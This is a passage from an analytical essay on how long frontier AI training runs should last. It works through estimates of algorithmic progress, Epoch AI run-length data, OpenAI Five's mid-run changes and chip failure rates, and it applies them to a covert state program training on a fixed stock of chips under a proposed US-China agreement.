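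Gundlach studied another small-scale case, a public contest to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible on eight H100s. The rules fix the data and the target, so better data can't help. From the contest and earlier records, he estimates algorithmic progress of 1.6x a year between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.2x including gains from better data and better use of it. These rates give limits of 15.6 and 11 months. He also looked for time savings that counting operations would miss, and found that they had made contest entries only about 1.1x faster since 2024.

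### What each rate implies

Estimates from later in 2026 have not settled the dispute. Ho's best guess in February was 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. In October, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and got about 2.5x, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. Because Tadepalli wanted to know how quickly AI systems become cheaper to run as researchers, the main estimate is about running models. The other three are about training. Policy documents also differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x, and *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives 3x to 60x.

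The table shows the limit for each rate, assuming price-performance improves 1.35x a year in every row. The last column, calculated as x · e^(1 − x), shows how well a developer who planned for 8.6 months would do if that row's rate were the true one.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Source of the rate | Longest worthwhile run | Effective compute of an 8.6-month run, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
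| 1.3x | Byrnes, core training methods only | 21.3 months | 73% |
| 1.7x | Hernandez and Brown, as used in 2022 | 14.4 months | 89% |
| 2x | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 12.1 months | 95% |
| 2.5x | Tadepalli | 9.9 months | 99% |
| 3x | Epoch AI, central value | 8.6 months | 100% |
| 6x | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 5.7 months | 91% |
| 10x | Ho, best guess | 4.6 months | 79% |
| 16x | MIRI, median | 3.9 months | 66% |
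| 60x | MIRI, weighted average | 2.7 months | 37% |

The fastest rate in the table is 46 times the slowest, but the limits differ by only a factor of eight, because the formula uses the logarithm of the rate. Misjudging the rate matters little in the middle of the table. A developer who plans an 8.6-month run loses less than a tenth of the possible effective compute if the true rate is 2x or 6x. The loss is serious only at the rates MIRI found, so it matters a good deal whether those rates belong in the formula.

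### Which kind of progress counts?

In the formula, algorithmic progress is what a developer gains by starting the same run later. For a frontier developer, that run is meant to produce a model better than any that exists. MIRI instead measured how quickly the computation needed to match an existing model falls, which it calls catch-up. It says that its estimate doesn't cover progress at the frontier.

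Distillation is one reason the two can differ. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97% of the original model's capability with 3% of the computation. The 3% excludes the computation used to train the original, which the smaller model depends on. A laboratory trying to build the most capable model has no stronger model to learn from, so it can't expect savings of this size. Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their main calculation for a similar reason, although developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation.

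The choice of models also inflates catch-up rates. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and separated the progress that all developers shared from the advantages of particular companies. Shared progress reduced the computation needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last periods in the data, or about 3.5x a year. Measured only by the smallest model that reached a fixed, fairly low score, the computation fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

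The 50-fold and 8,000-fold figures describe the most compute-efficient model anyone built. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between models near the top and bottom of the range, even after allowing for the developer and release date. A method that always selects the most efficient model will pick up lucky cases, specialised models and errors in the estimates of computation, none of which a developer can count on for its next run. The 3.5x figure is a better guide to the gain from waiting a year. It also doesn't depend on the assumption that weakened the 2024 estimate, because the analysis allows each major company its own level of efficiency.

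Part of even this progress may not belong in the formula, which should count only improvements that a developer can't adopt after starting a run. Many improvements come in post-training, the shorter stage that follows pre-training. They include the methods that teach a model to reason at length before answering, and Ho puts the gain from the first such models at roughly 10x on some benchmarks. A developer who began pre-training a year before those methods appeared could still apply them at the end. Ho's best guess of 10x a year includes post-training, so it is too high for this purpose, and the limit of 4.6 months is too short.

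Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for most of the measured gains. A developer can switch to better data halfway through a run but can't recover the computation already used on the old data. Some of the gain from data should therefore count, but nobody has measured how much. Gundlach is less convinced that the data itself improved so much. He thinks OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 far more efficiently with more of the same kind of text, instead of repeating a small set many times.

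For a frontier developer, a rate between 2x and 6x seems the most defensible, which gives a limit of roughly 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI's 3x is a reasonable central value, though the evidence for it is weaker than its wide use suggests. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues report in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the gain appears only in very large runs, so a developer with few chips may see less of it.

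A developer some way behind the frontier can learn from models that others have already released. If it only wants to match one of them, a catch-up rate is the right one to use, and MIRI's median of 16x would limit worthwhile runs to about four months. This faster rate holds only if other developers keep releasing stronger models and the follower can use them.

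## Do real training runs respect the limit?

All language models with a known training time were trained in six months or less, and the largest took about three. These runs are within the limit, but they are only weak evidence for it, because a developer who had never heard of the formula might also stop after three months. The longest run on record, for a game-playing system that OpenAI trained in 2018 and 2019, took almost ten months, and OpenAI changed the system's design more than twenty times during the run.

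### How long runs have lasted

Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the training run lengths of 38 frontier language models released since 2020. A model counted as frontier if it was among the five largest by training computation when it came out. Run lengths grew 1.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. If that continues, they will reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027 (August 2025 to September 2029).

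The crossing date depends on the limit as well as the trend. If runs keep getting 1.4x longer each year, a 6-month limit would move the crossing up to spring 2026, and a 12-month limit would delay it to spring 2028. These are release dates, because outsiders often don't know when a run began. A model released in May 2027 after an 8.6-month run must have started training by August 2026.

Epoch AI also lists run lengths for individual models. The table shows every language model on that list trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, plus four smaller ones for comparison.

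| Model | Developer | Released | Training computation (FLOP) | Run length (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 15 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 64 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 180 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 |
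| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 |
| EXAONE 4.0 (32B) | LG AI Research | July 2025 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 133 |

The six models above 10^25 FLOP each took between 89 and 104 days to train. GPT-4 and Grok 3 came out 23 months apart, and if run lengths had grown 1.4x a year, they would have nearly doubled in that time. Grok 3's run was five days shorter than GPT-4's, even though it used 17 times as much computation. Six models are a small sample, but they suggest that most of the growth in the length of the largest runs happened before 2023, and that May 2027 is probably too early for the crossing.

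The longest runs in the table were by developers with much less computing power. Falcon-180B took twice as long as Grok 3 and used about a hundredth of the computation. EXAONE 4.0 trained for 133 days and used even less. A developer short of chips can make up part of the difference by training for longer.

Grok 3 and EXAONE 4.0 are the only language models from 2025 in Epoch AI's list, which ends in July of that year. Any figure for 2026 is therefore an extrapolation. Many of the older figures are also estimates. In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, a 2024 interview with Filan, Sevilla said that the leading laboratories had become more reluctant to share such details. Epoch AI estimated the computation used to train Gemini 1.0 Ultra from guesses at Google's stock of chips and the length of the run, then compared the result with the model's benchmark scores. Sevilla thought the estimate could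 still be off by a factor of five. Epoch AI's draft *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* had estimates of both computation and run length for only 19 of 42 frontier models.

### What longer runs have contributed

Total FLOP is a product of several factors, so its growth can be divided among them. Epoch AI found that since 2018, the speed of the chips in large training runs had grown 1.41x a year, their number 1.69x and training time 1.53x. The last figure is higher than 1.4x because it covers a different period and selection of models. In growth rates, the share due to training time is

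ln 1.53 / (ln 1.41 + ln 1.69 + ln 1.53) = 0.33

or about a third. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training computation would drop from about 4.2x to 2.7x a year. To keep up the old pace, developers would have to increase the number of chips in a run by 2.6x a year instead of 1.7x.

They could do this by building larger clusters or by spreading a run over several, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, according to the Epoch AI draft. The draft also estimates that the world's stock of Nvidia computing power is growing 2.3x a year, so the largest runs would need an increasing share of it.

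Longer runs also ease the limits on data exchange that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated, because a nine-month run needs a third as many chips as a three-month run for the same total computation. Epoch AI allowed for runs of two to nine months when it estimated how far training could grow by 2030.

### The case against the formula

*Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tests whether developers behave as the formula assumes, using a list of 746 training runs merged from several Epoch AI datasets. Most of the runs had no recorded length, and only 95 were usable for most of the tests.

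The longest training run in the data lasted 4,320 hours, or six months, which exceeds only the shortest of the formula's limits, 5.4 months for all three trends together. The critique doesn't name this run, but its length and year, 2019, match OpenAI Five, the game-playing system. OpenAI Five trained for 180 days within a period of 296 days. The formula counts calendar time, because chips and algorithms keep improving while a run is paused. By that measure, OpenAI Five's run lasted 9.7 months, which also exceeds the 9.12-month limit for chips and budgets and is about a week short of the critique's 9.96-month limit for chips and algorithms.

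It also exceeds the 2025 limit of 8.6 months. The only other entry in Epoch AI's list that exceeds this limit is DreamerV3, a research system listed at 272 days. A single chip could have done all of DreamerV3's computation in that time, so the figure may be the total for separate experiments.

The critique also found that the average run used a chip that was 2.54 years out of date and offered about half of the available price-performance. Among runs above 10^20 FLOP, the average chip was three years out of date. Developers who delayed their runs to get better hardware would have used recent chips, so this is good evidence that the formula doesn't describe how developers make decisions. Many probably used chips they already had, whereas the formula assumes that they buy new ones for the run.

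Two further tests are weaker. The critique found that longer runs performed more operations per dollar, and inferred that developers could have gained by training for longer. Length explained about 85% of the variation in operations per dollar among the longer and larger runs. But operations per dollar are price-performance multiplied by time, so this correlation is almost automatic when run lengths differ as widely as these do. The critique also expected longer runs to use less cost-effective chips than shorter runs in the same year, and found no such pattern. At the 2022 rate of progress, a run that started two months earlier would use chips only about 5% less cost-effective, a difference that would be hard to find among 95 runs on many kinds of chips.

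The author also wrote to researchers, but many didn't answer or said they couldn't share the information. People associated with EleutherAI, a group that trains open language models, replied that progress was too hard to predict and that they didn't plan their runs around it. The critique concludes with more than 95% confidence that the formula does not describe past decisions. It still finds most of the limits plausible and proposes its own limit of about six months for runs before 2030, based on the longest run so far and the trend in each year's longest run.

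Sevilla replied in the comments that he still thought the argument gave a compelling upper bound, even though developers mostly worry about releasing late. He wrote that run lengths had grown by about 30% a year over the previous decade, and that growth at this rate from 90 days would lead to nine-month runs by 2030. He expected a bound of about a year to be "roughly binding".

The two sides disagree less than the critique's title suggests. Three-month runs are consistent with an upper limit of nine months, and the critique doesn't claim otherwise, but they do suggest that something else sets the length. Sevilla calls the limit "binding", which is a stronger claim than calling it an upper bound, because it implies that developers would train for longer if chips and algorithms improved more slowly. The data don't yet show that they would.

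Epoch AI's list also allows a rough check of Sevilla and colleagues' claim that each quarter's largest model comes from the laboratory whose run was closest to the best length. In the last quarter of 2021, the three largest language models came in the reverse of the predicted order. Megatron-Turing NLG used the most computation in a run of 32 days, followed by Gopher in 38 days and GLaM in 57. In the third quarter of 2023, Amazon used more computation for its Titan model in 48 days than the Technology Innovation Institute used for Falcon-180B in 180. The prediction does better in some other quarters, but differences in the number of chips can easily outweigh differences in run length.

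### Why companies stop after about three months

By the formula, a company that trains for 95 days when the best length is 8.6 months ends with 69% of the effective compute that the same budget could have provided. The formula also implies that a developer with ideal timing would have reached that level about three months sooner. This overstates the loss for a company that keeps its chips busy with other work before and after the run.

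A short run also has commercial advantages. The company can release a product before its competitors and start earning from it. Epoch AI expects investors to increase their spending in steps of perhaps tenfold, checking the returns from each step before paying for the next. They can't judge those returns until the model is in use, and a nine-month run would make them wait six months longer than a three-month run.

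Long runs are also riskier, because a serious error may force a developer to discard a half-finished run, and a longer run has more work to lose. In the interview with Filan, Sevilla cited a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that developers don't want to train a model for a very long time and then see the run go wrong. They prefer to increase the scale gradually and learn from each model.

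Nobody has measured how much each of these reasons contributes. Most of them depend on customers, investors and rivals, so they would matter much less to a state training in secret. The three months that companies choose are therefore a poor guide to how long a secret program would train.

OpenAI Five is an example of a developer training for longer because it had no more chips to add. The model lost matches against professional players at a tournament in August 2018. OpenAI explained the following year that the project had by then already been using nearly all of its computing power on this one model, so it could increase the total only by training for longer. Training continued for another eight months, by the end of which the model had used eight times as much computation.

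### Can a run absorb new algorithms?

When Sevilla explained to Filan why very long runs lose to later ones, he compared them to the race to sequence human DNA, in which a later project with better technology overtook one that had worked for years with early technology. But the older project changed its methods in response, and both finished a first draft at about the same time. If a training run can also change its methods partway through, starting early is less of a disadvantage than the formula implies.

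OpenAI Five is the best-documented attempt. It learned Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight for control of a map, by reinforcement learning. It played against itself and adjusted its parameters according to the results. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI kept the run going from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019 while the game, the inputs and the shape of the model changed.

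OpenAI called its method surgery. To give the model a new input or a larger layer, the developers built a new set of parameters of the required shape and chose the values so that the new model at first played just as the old one did. Where an exact match was impossible, they settled for an approximate one. The model then gradually learned to use the addition as training continued. OpenAI did this successfully more than twenty times, about once every two weeks, and also had many failed attempts. The makers of Dota 2 released a new version of the game shortly before OpenAI Five played the world champions. OpenAI switched the model to that version eight days before the match, and the model won 2–0.

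To find out how much surgery had saved, OpenAI trained a second model, Rerun, from scratch, using the final design and the final version of the game throughout.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 296 days, including 180 of training | About 2 months |
| Computation | 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against OpenAI Five |

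Berner and colleagues give two inconsistent lengths for Rerun. They date it from 18 May to 12 June 2019, which is 25 days, but also write that it took two months. Two months fits their other figures better. They report that OpenAI Five used one to three times as many machines as Rerun. To finish in 25 days, Rerun would have had to perform about 40% more operations a day than OpenAI Five averaged over its 180 days of training, which is hard to reconcile with using no more machines. Over two months, its daily rate would have been about 60% of OpenAI Five's.

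Surgery let OpenAI keep training one model through twenty changes in ten months, when starting again after each change would have taken 40. But that model levelled off at a lower standard than Rerun, which needed only a fifth of the computation and was still improving when OpenAI stopped it. By the end, starting late with the finished recipe was clearly the better choice.

The fivefold difference overstates how much extra computation surgery requires. OpenAI Five had to learn earlier versions of the game that Rerun never saw, and part of its computation went into experiments that produced the final recipe. Berner and colleagues point out that Rerun would have been impossible without the lessons from those experiments. Many of the changes also served to keep up with the game or cover more of it, rather than to make training more efficient, so the example is better evidence about continuing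 a run through changes to its task than about adopting better algorithms partway through.

Language models offer less evidence. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* reports a second-hand claim from people associated with EleutherAI that OpenAI changed chips partway through training GPT-4 and that this made the run longer. They also mentioned that developers sometimes switch to new training methods during a run.

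A small extension of the formula shows how much the objection could matter. Suppose that some improvements in algorithms can enter a run as soon as they appear, at no cost, and that these improvements have growth rate a. Everything else, meaning the chips and the rest of the recipe, stays as it was at the start date S and has growth rate r. Effective compute at the deadline T is then proportional to

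E(S) = e^(r·S) · ∫ e^(a·u) du, with u running from S to T

The first factor is the quality of what the developer fixes at the start. The integral adds up the operations, each weighted by the methods in use on the day the chips perform it. Setting the derivative to zero gives

L = ln(1 + a/r) / a

With price-performance improving 1.35x a year and algorithms 3x, the results are:

| Share of algorithmic growth that can enter during the run | Best run length |
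|---|---|
| None | 8.6 months |
| A quarter | 9.6 months |
| Half | 10.9 months |
| Three quarters | 13.0 months |
| All | 16.8 months |

If developers could adopt every improvement instantly and without loss, the limit would roughly double. It would still be below the 40 months that apply when only chips improve, because a new method makes only the remaining operations more productive. The early months of a very long run therefore contribute little, and the developer would do better to wait for faster chips. Given the losses in OpenAI Five, the rows for a quarter or a half seem more realistic than the last row, and they add one to two and a half months to the limit.

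### Where does a run begin and end?

Developers often add a new method to a model after its main training has ended. *Continued pre-training* means resuming the first stage of training on a finished model, usually with new data or a changed design. *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025) describes a small example. Some models are made up of many parts, called experts, and use only a few of them on each piece of input. The researchers wanted to let users vary how many experts are used. They first trained a base model on a trillion tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), which took 180,000 chip-hours. Testing several versions of the new method and some alternatives took another 90,000 chip-hours in total, but any one version needed only 80 billion more tokens, 8% as much data as the base model.

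If the base model and the later stage count as one run, that run started with an old recipe and added a new one near the end, at a small fraction of the original cost. If they count as two, both runs are short and the second begins from a very good starting point. The computation is the same either way, and only the recorded run length differs.

Reinforcement learning makes the end of a run even harder to define. A model that learns by attempting tasks produces its own training data, so the developer can continue for as long as performance improves. OpenAI Five trained this way by playing the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2. Developers now use reinforcement learning on language models after pre-training, and they can pause the training, release the model and resume later. Epoch AI's list gives a single training time for each model and doesn't separate the stages. Some of the apparent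 stability at around 90 days could therefore come from what developers choose to count as part of the run.

The limit applies most clearly to pre-training, because a developer who wants a better base model has to repeat that stage. Later stages can keep a base model useful for years, even if nobody would choose to pre-train for that long. An estimate of what a secret program could produce with hidden chips should therefore add up the computation in all stages, including any used to train a base model the program obtained from someone else.

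## What changes when a program cannot buy new chips?

Under Plan A, a state that trained in secret would mostly have to rely on chips it already holds. Plan A is a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to slow AI development together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the companies and factories that make advanced chips are all in those two countries or in states they can control. The two governments would tell the chipmakers to sell only to licensed customers, and would send auditors to check that they comply.

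A program that cannot buy new chips has no better hardware to wait for, so it should train for longer. But chips fail, and without replacements the last months of a long run contribute less than the first, which favours a shorter run. At recent rates of algorithmic progress, the lack of better hardware has a larger effect than chip failures.

### Waiting without better chips

With a fixed stock of N chips, only the recipe improves while the program waits, so effective compute is A(S) · N · (T − S) and the best length is

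L = 1/g_S

If algorithms improve 3x a year, the longest worthwhile run for a program that cannot buy new chips is 10.9 months. It is 8.6 months for an ordinary buyer with a flat budget, and 5.2 to 6.8 months for a company whose budget grows 2.5x a year.

A program that can improve its recipe partway through should train for longer still. If it could adopt every new method during the run, it would have no reason to delay the start. If it can adopt only a quarter of algorithmic progress during the run, the best length is 12.6 months, and if it can adopt half, 15.1 months.

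### When nobody replaces failed chips

Let δ be the attrition rate, the yearly rate at which the program permanently loses chips. After u years, a share e^(−δu) of the chips still works, so at δ = 0.09 about 91% survive the first year. The published work on run length has no formula for this situation, so the two formulas below are new extensions of Sevilla and colleagues' method. They differ in whether idle chips also fail.

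If chips fail only in use, the whole stock is intact on the start date, however long the program has waited. Effective compute is then proportional to

E = e^(g_S·S) · (1 − e^(−δ·L)) / δ, with S = T − L

The first factor is the quality of the recipe, and the rest is the average working time that each original chip contributes. Setting the derivative to zero gives

L = (1/δ) · ln(1 + δ/g_S)

With algorithms improving 3x a year, the best run lasts 10.5 months at δ = 0.09 and 10.0 months at δ = 0.20.

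If chips age whether the program uses them or not, waiting also wastes chips. Counting time from today, effective compute is proportional to

E = e^(g_S·S) · (e^(−δ·S) − e^(−δ·T)) / δ

and the best length is

L = (1/δ) · ln(g_S/(g_S − δ))

This gives a best run of 11.4 months at δ = 0.09 and 12.1 months at δ = 0.20, so attrition lengthens the best run here. Each month of delay improves the training recipe but shrinks the stock of chips, so the net gain from waiting grows at only g_S − δ. Once δ is as large as g_S, waiting has no net benefit.

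Real chips probably fall somewhere between the two cases, because heat and strain wear them out faster in use but some faults develop even in idle chips. At 3x a year, the choice between the cases hardly matters. Even if chips lasted only two years on average (δ = 0.5) and failed only in use, the best run would still last 9.0 months.

Attrition matters much more when algorithms do not improve. The program then gains nothing by waiting, so no finite length is best, and it should start immediately and train until the deadline or until the chips fail. In L years each original chip contributes an average of (1 − e^(−δL))/δ years of work, which cannot exceed 1/δ, or 11.1 chip-years per chip at δ = 0.09 and 5 at δ = 0.20. The total approaches this limit slowly. At δ = 0.09, ten years of continuous training yields 6.6 chip-years per chip.

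### How often do chips fail for good?

The most widely quoted failure rate for AI chips is 9% a year. AFP's *AI's $400 bn problem* (2025) attributes it to a Meta study of its Llama model. *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) gives the same figure, citing David Bader, a professor of data science, who puts the rate for ordinary processors at about 5%. The 9% figure appears to come from Meta's 2024 account of training Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, a fault interrupted the run about once every three hours. The chips or their memory caused about 220 of these interruptions, roughly half. Dividing 220 by the number of chips gives a failure rate of 1.34% in 54 days, or 9% a year.

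But the 9% figure is a rate of interruptions. A chip that crashed and then resumed work counts the same as one that Meta had to throw away, and a chip that crashed twice counts twice. The figure therefore overestimates permanent losses for a cluster like Meta's, though nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports chip replacements on Delta, a university supercomputer with 608 H100s and 448 A100s, Nvidia's previous generation. The operators replaced four A100s in 895 days and two H100s in 146 days, or about 0.4% and 0.8% a year. During those 146 days the H100s also had 24 uncorrectable memory errors, equivalent to 10% a year. That error rate is roughly the same as Meta's rate and about twelve times Delta's H100 replacement rate.

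Delta's figures probably understate how often chips fail under continuous training. Its A100s were busy 51% of the time and its H100s 41%, so if failures depend on hours of use, continuous training would raise the rates to about 0.7% and 2% a year. The H100 rate is also based on only two replacements, and by chance alone the true rate could be as high as 3% a year. Most of the severe memory errors on the A100s came from a few chips during the testing phase, and the operators probably replaced those before the count began, so a brand-new stock would lose more chips in its first months.

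Neither study follows chips into old age. The best record of that comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran 18,688 Nvidia chips from 2012 to 2019, but the failure rates implied by two papers that use its data differ about tenfold. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes a mean life of 2.8 years from the Titan data and sets the failure rate at 0.3 a year. *SSH-Net* (2026), which tests a method for predicting failures on Titan data, lists 19,319 chips. Of these, 3,093 first failed with a memory error and 1,127 by losing the connection to their host computer, the two faults that *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) identifies as grounds for replacing a chip. Together they affected 22% of the chips, or very roughly 3% to 4% a year. At 0.3 a year, nearly nine in ten would have failed by 2019. The 2.8-year mean is probably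 too low because it excludes chips that were still working when the laboratory switched Titan off.

Cooling made a large difference to how long identical chips lasted on Titan, where cold air entered from below. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* cites survival curves showing that over 95% of the chips in the coolest part of the machine survived three years. After six years, more than 90% of the chips closest to the cold air still worked, but only a little over 60% of those furthest from it. These figures correspond to failure rates of about 2% and 8% a year.

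Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reports a much shorter lifetime, one to three years, for chips that are busy 60% to 70% of the time. Its source is a specialist at Google's parent company whose name the outlet could not verify, quoted by an investor on social media. Goedecke thinks the quotation comes from a service that pays insiders for interviews, which gives them a reason to sound certain. He contrasts it with Google's statement that it has eight-year-old chips in constant use, and with a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which came out in 2020. Both companies have reasons to want their chips to look durable, but they made these claims under their own names.

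Other short estimates describe how long a chip stays worth running. AFP cites critics who say two or three years and Nvidia, which defends four to six. Tully (2026), in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race*, reports an investment firm's view that the hardware can be worthless in as little as three years. These estimates depend on better chips being for sale. A company scraps a working chip because a new one would earn more from the same electricity, but a program that can't buy a new one keeps the old one, so the chip's physical life matters more. *How long can Big Tech’s AI bet really last?* quotes an estimate of five to ten years for physical life.

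For the first few years, a rate of 1% to 4% a year best fits the counts of permanent failures. A rate of 9% is cautious, and 20%, equivalent to an average life of five years, is pessimistic. The low rates can't hold for decades, because parts of the chips wear out. At 1% a year, the ceiling of 1/δ would be 100 chip-years of work per chip. If every chip lasted exactly M years in use, the ceiling would be M chip-years per chip, so 5 to 10 is a more sensible range than 100 for a program that trains indefinitely.

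### Interruptions, checkpoints and spares

Most faults go away after a restart. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) reports between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days in two of Meta's research clusters. At those rates, an average server fails between one and six times a year, too often for every failure to be permanent. Hardware failures affected less than 1% of jobs but 19% of chip time, because a large job can stop when any one of its chips fails.

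Jobs on large clusters are therefore interrupted more often than jobs on small ones. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a job on 100,000 chips would fail within half an hour even if each network link lasted five years on average. At the per-chip interruption rate of Meta's Llama run, a program with 1,000 chips would be interrupted about every two days, and one with 100 chips about every three weeks.

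Developers limit the damage by regularly saving copies of the run, called checkpoints. If the program with 1,000 chips saved one every hour, it would lose half an hour of work per interruption on average, or about 1% of its time. Saving and restarting take time too. On Delta, one memory error put a server out of action for two minutes and another for 19 hours. Cui and colleagues cite earlier work in which checkpoint overhead was as high as 40%, though a program that planned to train for a year would have a strong reason to reduce it.

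Some faults slow a chip without stopping it, and these are harder to notice. Because the chips in a run regularly wait for one another's results, one slow chip can delay many others. *MCCL* reports that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average and those from faulty hardware can last much longer.

These losses all reduce utilisation. If they take the same share of every month, they lower total compute without changing the best run length, because a constant factor drops out of the derivation. Treating Meta's 9% as permanent attrition and also lowering utilisation for the same interruptions would count them twice.

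Cui and colleagues estimate from simulations that an operator needs 5% extra capacity to keep a large job available 99.9% of the time. A company can buy the extra chips, but a secret program has to set aside chips it could otherwise use in the run. The attrition formulas assume that the program keeps no spares and continues the run on whatever chips still work. At δ = 0.09, a 10.5-month run ends with 92% of its chips and averages 96%, so the loss is small if the training software can spread the work over fewer chips without much delay.

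### How much algorithmic progress would reach the program?

For a secret program, g_S covers every improvement the program could use if it started training later, whether from published research, leaks or its own staff. An agreement could reduce all three. It might forbid some research, as the one drafted by Scher and colleagues would, and it would leave researchers with less computation for experiments.

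Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates how much the second channel alone would achieve. He catalogued 36 improvements to pre-training used in two leading open models, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and worked out how much computation went into the paper that introduced each one. The transformer came from experiments on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently, although testing some of them took many chips. A limit of eight H100s per researcher, or a limit equal to the total computation used to train GPT-2, would have ruled out only about half of the list.

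Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and most later tests at full scale, so they understate how much computation innovation took. On the other hand, researchers under a limit would use computation more sparingly or run their machines for longer. The computation behind a typical improvement is also growing 2.5x a year. Barnett projects a median of 10^24 FLOP by 2028, excluding improvements that need almost no computation. That is the size at which Scher and colleagues would ban a training run, but Barnett's figure is a total over many experiments, each of which could stay below the limit.

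If all 36 improvements were equally valuable, losing half of them would halve the exponential growth rate. Algorithms would then improve 1.7x a year instead of 3x, and the best run on a fixed stock of chips would last about 22 months.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) expect a stronger effect. They study the time horizon, a measure by the evaluation group METR of how long the tasks that AI models can complete would take a human. In their model, investment in computation drives algorithmic progress. They derive that computation and time horizons must grow in proportion, because both grew steadily between 2019 and 2025. Taken literally, the model implies that a freeze on computation would eventually stop algorithmic progress too. However, they describe their experimental evidence as limited, and a relationship derived from years of steady growth may not hold during a freeze.

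Plan A would restrict algorithms more than computation, partly because of secret programs. A defender of the plan writes in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't". A hidden program might benefit from a licensed developer's new training method, but not from its new data centre. A commenter asks what would prevent such a program from rediscovering the forbidden algorithms itself. The post does not answer this directly, and it notes substantial uncertainty about covert projects in general.

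The program's own research would need chips from the same stock. This is less of a drawback than it seems, because the program can use its chips for experiments while it waits to start its main run. But if chips fail only in use, those experiments wear out some of the stock before the run begins.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

A program with few chips can't count on methods that help only big models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares methods by how much less computation they need for the same result. From published results, it estimates a gain of 20x to 50x for the transformer and 7x to 11x for dividing a model into experts (mixture of experts), and it considers both gains to depend on scale. It expects two other methods to work at any size, each with a gain of about 1.7x. These are layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside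 a model within a steady range, and rotary position embeddings, which encode word order.

They also trained two small models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and measured the gain from each method. A value below 1 means the method wasted computation. The first two methods in the table change how a model relates the words in a text to one another. The combination in the last row includes FlashAttention, a faster way of doing that calculation.

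| Method | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together | 3.48x | 1.80x |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware can't stop progress, because some methods help at every scale. The methods in the first two rows do better in the larger model, which fits their distinction between methods that depend on scale and methods that don't. But the gain from the supposedly scale-independent combination fell by half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes can't establish a trend, and the training runs stopped after 50,000 of the about 600,000 steps in a full run. Still, the experiment gives little reason to assume that a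 gain of 3.5x would carry over to a model of useful size.

A secret program could also train at larger scales than a university laboratory. Sanderson and colleagues find that the main benefits of mixture of experts appear above about 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s would reach that total in ten weeks. A program with a few hundred chips could therefore use the scale-dependent methods already published, and it would start with most of the gains of the past decade. DeepSeek-V3 is an encouraging precedent for a developer short of the best chips. Its training took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a weaker version of the H100, while the comparable Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million GPU-hours on H100s. Some observers doubt DeepSeek's figure.

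Future gains are less certain. If licensed developers keep building larger clusters, as Plan A would let them, some of their discoveries will help only at scales that a fixed stock of chips can't reach. If the agreement caps everyone's computation, fewer people will be able to find better methods. A comment on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* says that sudden design improvements that work with far less computation than the frontier uses have been rare. Each point suggests that g_S would be lower for a secret program than for a frontier company today.

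### The best length at slower rates

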